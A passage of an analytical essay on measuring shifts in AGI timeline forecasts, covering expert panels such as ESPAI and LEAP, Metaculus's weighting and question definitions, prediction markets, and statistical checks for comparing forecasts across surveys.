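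When new results appear, comparing the dates alone will understate any shortening of timelines. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that alone should move their 50% year from 2047 to about the early 2050s. A survey at the start of 2027 that again reported 2047 would therefore mean that researchers had shortened their timelines by several years.

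## Panels that ask the same people again

ESPAI questions a fresh sample of researchers each time, so its organizers can't say how many of the 2023 respondents would have given a later date a year earlier. In a panel, the same people answer the same question again. If person i gives AGI by 2040 a probability of pᵢ in the first survey and qᵢ in the second, the average changes by

ΔF = [(q₁ − p₁) + (q₂ − p₂) + … + (qₙ − pₙ)] / n.

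Each term is one person's change of mind. There is no composition effect, because nobody has joined or left.

A panel can also measure a change with fewer people than two separate samples would need. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of σ in each survey, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is r. The standard error of the average change is then σ√(2(1 − r)/n) for a panel of n people and σ√(2/n) for two separate samples of n people each. If r is 0.8, a panel of 100 people is as precise as two separate samples of 500 each.

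### Problems with asking again

Some panelists stop answering, for reasons that may have to do with AI. Suppose 50 people give AGI by 2040 a 60% chance and another 50 give it 20%, for an average of 40%. A year later nobody has changed their mind, but only 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second reply. The average of those 60 replies is 47%, so comparing the two survey averages would show a false rise of seven points. Limiting the comparison to the 60 people who answered both surveys correctly shows no change.

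But this matched comparison fails if people leave because their opinions are changing. Suppose half of a panel of 100 people raise their probability by ten points, and the other half, who are losing interest in AGI, lower theirs by ten. If 40 people from the first half and 20 from the second reply, the matched average rises by more than three points, although the full panel's average has not changed.

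Answering surveys can change what people think. A researcher who is asked to estimate when AGI will arrive may start reading about it, and after several surveys she may no longer be typical of her colleagues. She may also remember her earlier answer and repeat it to look consistent, which would hide a real change in her view.

Panels also become less representative of the field over time. Repeated answers from researchers who joined a panel in 2016 can show whether they have changed their minds, but not what people who entered the field later think. Organizers can add new members every year and report their answers separately, or survey a new sample alongside the panel.

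### The 2019 re-interviews

*Forecasting AI Progress* was, as far as its researchers knew, the first study to question the same people twice about AI timelines. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies, including 49 with HLMI forecasts that they could match to the same person's earlier ones. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

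The result also depended on the question format. In separate tests, the change was significant for the fixed-years answers (p = 0.03) but not for the fixed-probabilities answers (p = 0.86). Even if nothing has changed, two independent tests will give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 10% of the time, so the fixed-years result is weak evidence of longer timelines.

With so few people, the panel could have missed a large change. A sample of n people has an 80% chance of detecting an average change, at the usual 5% significance level, if the change is at least

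2.8 × (standard deviation of individual changes) / √n.

With 49 people, the smallest change the panel could reliably detect is 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes. Waiting times vary so widely that it makes sense to measure them on a logarithmic scale. In the team's larger 2019 sample of 289 people, the standard error for the effect of question format was 0.195, which implies that the logarithm of the expected wait had a standard deviation of about 0.195 × √289 / 2 ≈ 1.7. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.8, individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 1.05. The smallest detectable change would then be 0.42 on the log scale, which means waits lengthening or shortening by a factor of about 1.5. The table converts this into dates, starting from an unchanged forecast of 2062.

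| Correlation between a person's two answers | Smallest detectable move earlier | Smallest detectable move later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 years, to 2047 | 22 years, to 2084 |
| 0.5 | 21 years, to 2041 | 40 years, to 2102 |

These figures are rough, since the team used different tests and the true correlation may lie outside this range. But they suggest that the panel was too small to detect its own 14-year shift reliably, and would probably have missed a drop like ESPAI's 13-year one between 2022 and 2023. Detecting a 14-year lengthening would have taken roughly 110 to 270 people. Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasts were stable, but their results are equally compatible with a substantial lengthening. They called for larger panels over longer periods.

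Only 14% of the people who replied had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Respondents educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, so the panel probably underrepresented short timelines. This can't explain the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both forecasts, three years apart, but it makes the result a less reliable guide to the views of the other 303.

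For narrower tasks, the panel and the new sample seemed to move in opposite directions. New respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks. For example, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 respondents put that date at 2059. But among panelists who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the expected waits for such tasks had grown longer (p = 0.041). Newcomers to the field may have been more optimistic than the people who answered in 2016, a difference that a panel can reveal.

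Changes to the questions could also explain this. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. In a comment on a post by Grace (2022), a member of the 2019 team wrote that panelists had received their exact 2016 questions. The paper confirms that the HLMI question was repeated but describes new wording and new time periods for the narrower tasks, so HLMI is the only item for which both surveys clearly asked the same question.

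According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organizers contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them the same questions again. Their summary doesn't report this group's results separately. Those results could show whether timelines kept lengthening after 2019, as they had since 2016, although the answers were collected just before ChatGPT appeared.

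### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger, and its members answer questions far more often. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey them monthly for at least three years, asking five or six forecasting questions each time. Murphy and colleagues say they sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult.

The panel's organizers recruited computer scientists from among the most-cited researchers in AI and people who had written top-rated conference papers. They found economists through citations, an existing panel of American economists and conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, they looked for contributors to leading AI models and employees of well-funded companies. For policy, they approached research staff at think tanks and similar organizations. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people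 in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invitees recommend others.

| Field | People on the sampling lists | Number of these who completed a survey | Experts in the panel, by current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 339 |

The last column is larger, probably because it includes people who joined through recommendations or the *Time* lists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

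About 7% of the people on the sampling lists took part, but only 3.5% of those from industry did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of the experts who answered the first survey but 14% of the original invitees. Employees of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. This suggests that the imbalances they measured had little effect on the results, but the sample may still be skewed in ways they didn't measure.

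The institute pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The payments seem to encourage real effort, as the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Even so, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third.

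The effort also makes panelists less typical of their fields. An expert who had completed eight waves at 44 minutes each would have spent about six hours on AI forecasts. The surveys supply past data and background information, and panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes the results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that having the same information makes panelists' errors more alike.

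### The first repeated question

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

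The institute calculated the average level each person expected and compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If individual changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9. The panel started with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people were experts, and the standard error of the experts' average change would be about 0.9 / √204 ≈ 0.06. The experts' average rose by 0.20, about three times the standard error, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

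Drop-out could have exaggerated the rise. The 264 people are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three surveys. If two-thirds of the experts also stayed, and those who left would not have changed their forecasts, the average rise for all the experts would have been about 0.13. The missing third would have had to lower their forecasts by about 0.4 on average to cancel the rise.

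The public's answers help test whether taking surveys makes people expect more from AI. Members of the public received the same questions and background information, but their average rose by only 0.07, so repeated surveys alone probably don't explain the experts' rise, although experts may respond differently to the same information. The superforecasters' shift, which narrowed their gap with the experts from 0.36 to 0.17, is harder to interpret because they could have moved in response to new evidence about AI or because they had seen the experts' forecasts.

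The repeated question asks about AI's impact by 2040, not when AGI will arrive, although the institute titled its summary *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A forecaster could raise her estimate because she expects AGI sooner, or because she expects businesses to adopt existing kinds of AI faster. The numbered levels are ranks, so a rise of 0.20 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years or amount of economic output.

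LEAP first asked about the date of AGI in the same wave. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. We can't tell whether these forecasts are changing because there is only one set of answers.

The summaries of the next two published waves give no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers panelists' estimates of risks such as catastrophes and cybercrime. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave in June and July 2026, covers their forecasts of life expectancy, economic growth and other possible benefits. If the institute repeats the AGI question after nine months, as it did with the impact question, the first comparison will come in early 2027.

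### The 2022 tournament

The same institute asked about AGI in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament ended on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the median answers.

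| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The LEAP experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, slightly lower than the 45.5% that experts gave in the tournament. LEAP's superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%. That is roughly twice the figure that superforecasters gave in the tournament for 2050.

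Taken literally, the results show that superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner and experts expect it slightly later. The experts' result means very little because no more than 15 experts answered in 2022 and most were not AI specialists. The change among superforecasters is more interesting because both groups of superforecasters had shown their accuracy in similar contests. But the tournament relied on one philosopher's judgment, while LEAP relies on a vote of its panelists about a commercial system with a stated level of performance and cost.

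A survey after the tournament showed how much such differences can matter. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the tournament's 20.5% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. ChatGPT came out during the survey, which would more likely have raised forecasts than lowered them. Many more superforecasters answered the later survey (78), so the difference could come from the people as well as the definition. Because two questions asked only months apart produced a gap this large, the apparent doubling between 2022 and 2026 is weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds.

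### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Both projects asked about events that would happen soon enough to check. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The table shows the chances that forecasters had given to this and to the scores AI reached on three tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

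| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters were not cautious about every technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known results.

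LEAP's panelists made similar errors. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence of a leap in AI's general ability.

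In the spring 2026 wave, panelists forecast the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase panelists expected for the whole year had already happened.

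The experts' longer forecast implied that progress would soon slow sharply. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is one doubling every seven months. But the median expert gave a 50% chance of AI reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling every two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert held both views. Still, if task lengths keep doubling every seven months, AI will reach eight hours in 2027, and many panelists will have to revise their forecasts.

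Some low forecasts reflect the rules of the question more than doubts about AI. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI a 3% chance or less of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize's organizers wait at least two years after publication before making an award, so they could have expected a solution and still given a low number.

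How far a missed forecast should move an AGI date depends on what the forecaster thinks the two have in common. Consider a superforecaster who gave fast AI progress a 10% chance in 2022. She thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 had a 15% chance if progress was fast and 0.9% if it was slow, which gives 2.3% overall. She gave AGI by 2050 a 60% chance in the fast case and 16% in the slow one, or about 20% overall. After the gold-medal result, Bayes' rule raises her probability of fast progress to

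0.10 × 0.15 / 0.023 ≈ 65%,

and her probability of AGI by 2050 to about 45%. If she had considered the Olympiad equally likely in both cases, the same surprise would have left her at 20%.

Many forecasters don't seem to connect their short-term and long-term forecasts closely. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for narrower tasks and their dates for human-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. LEAP can test the connection more directly, because it will have each person's short-term errors and later revisions. If the panelists who underestimated AI the most also move their AGI dates the most, that would suggest they are revising because of the evidence.

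## Forecasting platforms and their changing crowds

LEAP's organizers can follow each panelist, but readers of a forecasting platform usually see only a combined figure. Metaculus, the platform that writers on AGI quote most often, has shown a predicted date for AGI almost every day since 2020. The forecasters behind that date keep changing, and they can revise their forecasts at any time or leave them untouched for years.

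### How Metaculus produces a date

Each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines the curves into a "Community Prediction", which it describes as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency. It displays the date by which the combined curve reaches a 50% probability.

Under the published rule, the site ranks forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each one a weight proportional to

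e^(√n).

This weighting heavily favors recent forecasts when a question has many forecasters. About 1,900 people have forecast on the main AGI question. If all their forecasts were still active, the newest 60 would have half the total weight and the newest 200 would have 91%.

Suppose the newest 100 forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and the other 1,800 give it 30%. The plain average is 32%. But the newest 100 have 70% of the weight, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51%, and the median date falls before 2030. A headline that cites 1,900 forecasters may therefore mostly reflect the opinions of a small, recent group.

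The platform has also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. It hides this figure until a question closes, and the main AGI question is scheduled to close on December 24, 2199.

### The weak and strong questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The weak one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on January 18, 2020. The strong one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), opened on August 23, 2020. Each requires a single unified system to pass four tests, so a bundle of specialized programs doesn't count.

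| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests everyday knowledge | 90% on average in MMLU, a test of many subjects, and 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test |
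| Game or physical task | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with under 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

The strong question's criteria have changed since it opened. Its programming test uses APPS, which researchers released nine months after the question opened, in May 2021, so the test can't have been among the original criteria. People who forecast in 2020 were answering a question that differed in at least this respect.

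Metaculus once called the target of its weak question "an artificial general intelligence", but the current title does not use that label. Quotations of the question's text also differ on whether the system is allowed to have trained on ten or more SAT exams, which suggests that Metaculus changed that condition too. Metaculus administrators later clarified that the Loebner standard means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

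Current AI easily meets the SAT and Winograd standards and the 90% average on MMLU. People disagree about what is keeping the weak question from resolving. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest requirement because it is the only adversarial one. A trader who bet against weak AGI in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so a developer can't settle the matter by entering it. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

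Robotics is the obvious obstacle for the strong question. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarizes an analysis from when the median was mid-2030. The analysis found AI closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and further behind in robotics and coding. Coding has advanced a lot since then, but assembling the model car still requires a robot.

A question with four tests resolves only when a system passes the last of them. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which one system could first pass each test, the earliest possible resolution date is

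T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four tests an independent 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2028. The chance that all four are passed by then is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, so her median is after 2028. A developer then publishes a successful run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the four tests. The chance rises to 0.8³ ≈ 51%, and her median moves to before the end of 2028. Yet the system may be no more capable than it was a week earlier, when nobody had tried it on the game.

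The two dates can move in opposite directions. During October 2025, the strong date moved earlier, from October to June 2033, while the weak date moved later, from August 15 to October 17, 2027. Changes this small may be noise, but they are hard to read as a single change of opinion about general ability.

80,000 Hours considers the strong definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it doesn't test whether AI can carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

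### From 50 years to five

The best-known claim about Metaculus is that its AGI forecast fell from 50 years away to five years away over four years. It comes from a chart caption in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The caption calls the figure a "mean", but the article's text calls it a median and describes a definition of AGI that includes robotics, so the chart must show the strong question. The weak question's date was only about two years away by then.

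The strong question's distribution in February 2025 shows that "five years" must be a median rather than a mean. Metaculus put the probability at 25% by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038, with 1.7% after 2199. Even if all the probability fell on the earliest dates these figures allow, the mean wait would be more than seven years.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
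|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
| Later in 2020 | — | About 2070 |
| March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August to October 2027 | June to October 2033 |
| January 2026 | — | November 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
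| Early December 2026 | — | April 2030 |

The first weak date is inferred from an article in The Decoder, which put the forecast for 2026 about 25 years earlier than the one from early 2020.

In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put the forecast date for strong AGI about ten years away. About 40 years of the forecast's 45-year fall had therefore happened within 31 months of the question's opening, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

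*AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), by the investment firm ARK Invest, includes a similar chart of Metaculus data, in which the expected wait falls from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8. ARK describes the strong question's criteria, but it labels the 80 years as an average from before GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 about three months before that question opened, so the 80-year figure must come from another source. The chart also extrapolates from past revisions to show what would happen "if forecast error continues". The trend didn't hold, because the January 2024 forecast of eight years pointed to early 2032, and two years later the date was November 2033, still almost eight years away.

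In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) links the lengthening of timelines that year to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their gains in mathematics and coding had not carried over to messier tasks, and much of the improvement came from longer thinking time, which would be expensive to increase again. He isn't confident that this explains the change.

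Metaculus's median date for strong AGI then moved earlier again during 2026. By early December it was April 15, 2030, only 11 days later than in February 2025. Timelines had still shortened somewhat, because the February 2025 forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 10, 2026. Once that date had passed without AGI, the old forecast implied a median of about 2033 or 2034.

The weak question's predicted date has moved later as time has passed. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, and two years away in both December 2024 and June 2026.

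### Newcomers and old forecasts

The strong question opened in August 2020 and had 1,499 forecasters by February 2025. Its first forecasts must have come from a much smaller group, probably people who already followed the site. 80,000 Hours observes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. News about a new system may bring in more such people just as existing users are revising their forecasts.

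Between February and October 2025, the number of forecasters rose by about 300, to 1,800. If no earlier forecaster had revised in that time, the newcomers would have had about 98% of the weight by October. Many earlier forecasters probably did revise, which would make the true share lower, but it can't be worked out from the displayed date. Newcomers can also push a forecast later, and the strong date moved more than three years later during those months.

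Recency weighting partly solves the problem of abandoned forecasts by giving them almost no influence. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* acknowledges that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for resubmitting the same forecast. When someone reaffirms an old forecast of 2060, it counts as new again and moves the community's date later, although her opinion hasn't changed.

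Slow revision is a separate problem. A forecaster quoted in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* admits he is slow to update on questions he rarely follows. When such a question reaches the front page, he may revise his forecast, usually toward the crowd's. This makes the crowd look more unanimous without adding information.

The range of dates causes less distortion than it might, because on both questions forecasters can place probability after the last date shown, around the end of 2199. That probability covers both "after 2199" and "never", and on the strong question it was only 1.7% in February 2025. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. The later cutoff explains some of the difference, but people who doubt that AGI will ever come also seem to be scarce on Metaculus or to have little weight in its forecast.

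### Weak rewards for distant questions

Metaculus scores a forecast only when the question resolves. Someone who correctly expects AGI in 2070 will wait more than 40 years for her points, and someone who says "never" will wait until 2199. A forecaster who cares only about scores she will receive by 2036 does best to put all her probability before 2036, even if she thinks AGI has just a 20% chance of arriving by then, because a later arrival can't affect those scores. Few people are likely to be so calculating, but to the extent that forecasters care about scores, they have an incentive to predict early dates.

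Metaculus doesn't score annulled or ambiguous questions. It annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts* after 185 people had answered it. The AGI questions could also go unscored if their tests become obsolete, as the Loebner contest already has.

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points to other motives, including yearly leaderboards, tournament prizes and the desire to be right. The leaderboards and prizes depend on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus also had to limit its own analysis of AI forecasts to questions with known answers. It found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive ones on those questions.

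### What individual histories could show

Despite these problems, Metaculus has advantages over a collection of unrelated surveys. Its criteria have changed far less than the definitions in the surveys from 1972 to 2018. The site discourages changes once a question is open and usually records those it makes. Anyone can look up the community's past forecasts, so writers don't have to rely on memory.

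The site also records when each user made and revised a forecast, so a researcher could take everyone who answered in both 2022 and 2026 and track how the same people's forecasts changed. No published study appears to have done this for the AGI questions, so we don't know how much of the fall from 50 years to five came from people changing their minds.

80,000 Hours lists a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 for Metaculus and by 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and labels the two definitions as the same. But according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's criteria were stricter than those of Metaculus's weak question and easier than those of its strong one. The superforecasters gave the later date for the easier milestone, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. The gap must come from the people, the way they were asked or the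 two or more years between the forecasts.

Metaculus forecasts are also not independent of the individual forecasts that journalists quote. In December 2026, the page for the strong question listed the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors pointing to earlier AGI.

### Prediction markets and combined dashboards

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders can lose their stakes, which gives them a reason to correct a bad price. This incentive is weaker when a question resolves far in the future. Suppose a share bought in 2026 pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has not arrived by then, and a trader considers this 50% likely. With interest at 4% a year, the share is worth 0.50 / 1.04¹⁴ ≈ $0.29 to her when she buys it. Unless the market pays interest, skeptics will bid less than the probability they assign,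 and AGI will look more likely than traders believe it is.

Manifold, which uses play money, has a copy of Metaculus's strong question. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave an expected date of 2036, about three years later than Metaculus's dates from January and June. Manifold's figure is a mean and Metaculus's is a median, so a single distribution with a long tail of late dates could produce both. Manifold's question also had only 23 traders.

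Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 had more traders, at 268. It stood at 29% in March 2025. Interpolating linearly between the 25% and 50% dates that Metaculus had displayed in December gives about 31% for the same deadline. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the market's description quoted the Metaculus date and its traders could have copied it.

Tables and dashboards that combine forecasts can create artificial trends. The "Metaculus median" column in a Longterm Wiki table starts in 2018, two years before either AGI question opened, and appears to switch from the strong question to the weak one partway down. A reader would see a steep fall in the median where the definition became easier to meet.

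Averaging the two questions' dates doesn't solve this. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave September 3, 2027, for the weak question and November 8, 2030, for the strong one. A dashboard that averaged them would show April 2029, which isn't the forecast for either milestone. If AI then passed the weak question's tests and the dashboard dropped that question, its date would jump to November 2030, so AI's progress would make AGI appear 19 months further away.

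## How to test a claim that timelines have shortened

A claim that timelines have shortened compares two forecasts, but articles often leave out the older one, so the first step is to find it. The next is to trace both forecasts to the survey, platform or person they came from, and to note who answered and what they were estimating. The relevant date for each is when people answered, which can be long before publication. When the journal version of ESPAI appeared, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described the forecast as released "this month", but the researchers surveyed had answered in October 2023.

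### Seven checks

1. Make sure both forecasts concern the same event under the same assumptions. If they don't, an earlier date in the newer forecast supports the claim only when the newer milestone is the stricter one.

2. Compare answers to the same question format, combined by the same method. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* includes a survey taken after the 2022 forecasting tournament. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. A pollster who asked for probabilities one year and agreement the next could report a rise of 12 points without anyone changing their mind.

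3. Compare the probability of arrival by one calendar year, such as 2040, as well as the medians. Averages of years can leave people out. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong track records, published AGI forecasts from eight of its members. The average year for a 90% chance, 2164, covers only six of them, because the other two never reach 90%. The average probability of AGI by 2100, 81%, covers all eight.

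4. Hold the mix of people constant. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If people like Anthropic's staff made up 5% of one poll's respondents and 25% of the next, the overall figure would rise by 0.20 × 52 ≈ 10 points.

5. Work out what the older forecast implies after the years that have passed without AGI. Samotsvety's members gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and their average 50% year was 2041. If 2030 ends without AGI and they learn nothing else, their new 50% year is when the old forecast reached 0.5 + 0.31/2 = 65.5%, which is in the 2050s. If they still said 2041, they would have shortened their timelines by at least ten years.

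6. Attach a sampling interval to the change, and find out what any published interval measures. Samotsvety's "95% CI" for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059, but it describes the spread of the eight members' answers. The standard error of their average is 9/√8 ≈ 3.2 years. If the eight were a random sample of similar forecasters, the average for all such forecasters would probably lie between 2034 and 2049. For two independent samples, the standard error of the change is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a change of less than about twice that could be chance.

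7. Count the people who did not move. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters' most common forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" in nine months. This sounds like a general change of mind, but most panelists had moved by one level or less.

A claim is supported if it passes these checks and the change is larger than chance or the passage of time would produce. It is weakly supported if two real forecasts exist but some difference between them could explain much of the change. The forecasts are not comparable if the older one is missing or if nobody can adjust for the differences.

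Claims about one person need fewer checks. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared Kokotajlo's new forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive with the one he had given about three months earlier. The new date was sooner, which supports the claim that his timeline shortened. A claim about experts in general would need forecasts from many more people.

### Joining two series when the wording changes

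Survey organizers sometimes have to change a question because a test has become obsolete or a phrase has confused people. They can keep results comparable across years by asking a random half of one sample the old version and the other half the new one. Because the halves are random, the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the wording.

Suppose a survey asks for the probability of AGI by 2040, and in 2029 the organizers remove physical work from the definition.

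| Round | Old wording | New wording | Estimate for the old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | — | 30% |
| 2029 | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 2031 | — | 57% | 45% |

In 2029, the two wordings gave results 12 percentage points apart (50% and 38%). Subtracting that gap from the 2031 result of 57% gives 45%, so the forecast has risen by 15 points from 30% in 2027. Without the adjustment, the rise would appear to be 27 points.

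The adjustment adds uncertainty because the gap is also an estimate. Suppose 400 people answer each version in each round, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Each average has a standard error of 30/√400 = 1.5 points. The adjusted change depends on four averages, so its standard error is 1.5 × √4 = 3 points. The rise is therefore 15 points, plus or minus about 6. With the same wording throughout, the margin would be about 4 points.

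ESPAI's organizers used random groups this way in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had added an example about reducing bias to their definition of AI safety research, so they gave some respondents the old definition and others the new one. The two groups' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56), and the organizers pooled the responses.

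This method assumes that the gap stays the same from one round to the next. That assumption can fail badly, as ESPAI's questions about every task (HLMI) and every occupation (FAOL) show. Both questions went to random groups in three rounds, so they can serve as two wordings of one question. In 2022 the FAOL date was 104 years later than the HLMI date. If the organizers had then dropped the HLMI question and estimated its 2023 date from FAOL, they would have calculated 2116 − 104 = 2012, 11 years before the survey.

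A ratio works better in this case. The 2022 respondents' wait for FAOL was 142/37 ≈ 3.8 times as long as their wait for HLMI. Dividing the 93-year wait for FAOL in 2023 by 3.8 gives an HLMI wait of 24 years, or 2047, which matches the 2023 survey's HLMI forecast. But the ratio was only 2.7 in 2016. Applying that ratio to the 2022 FAOL forecast would have put HLMI in about 2075, whereas the respondents said 2060.

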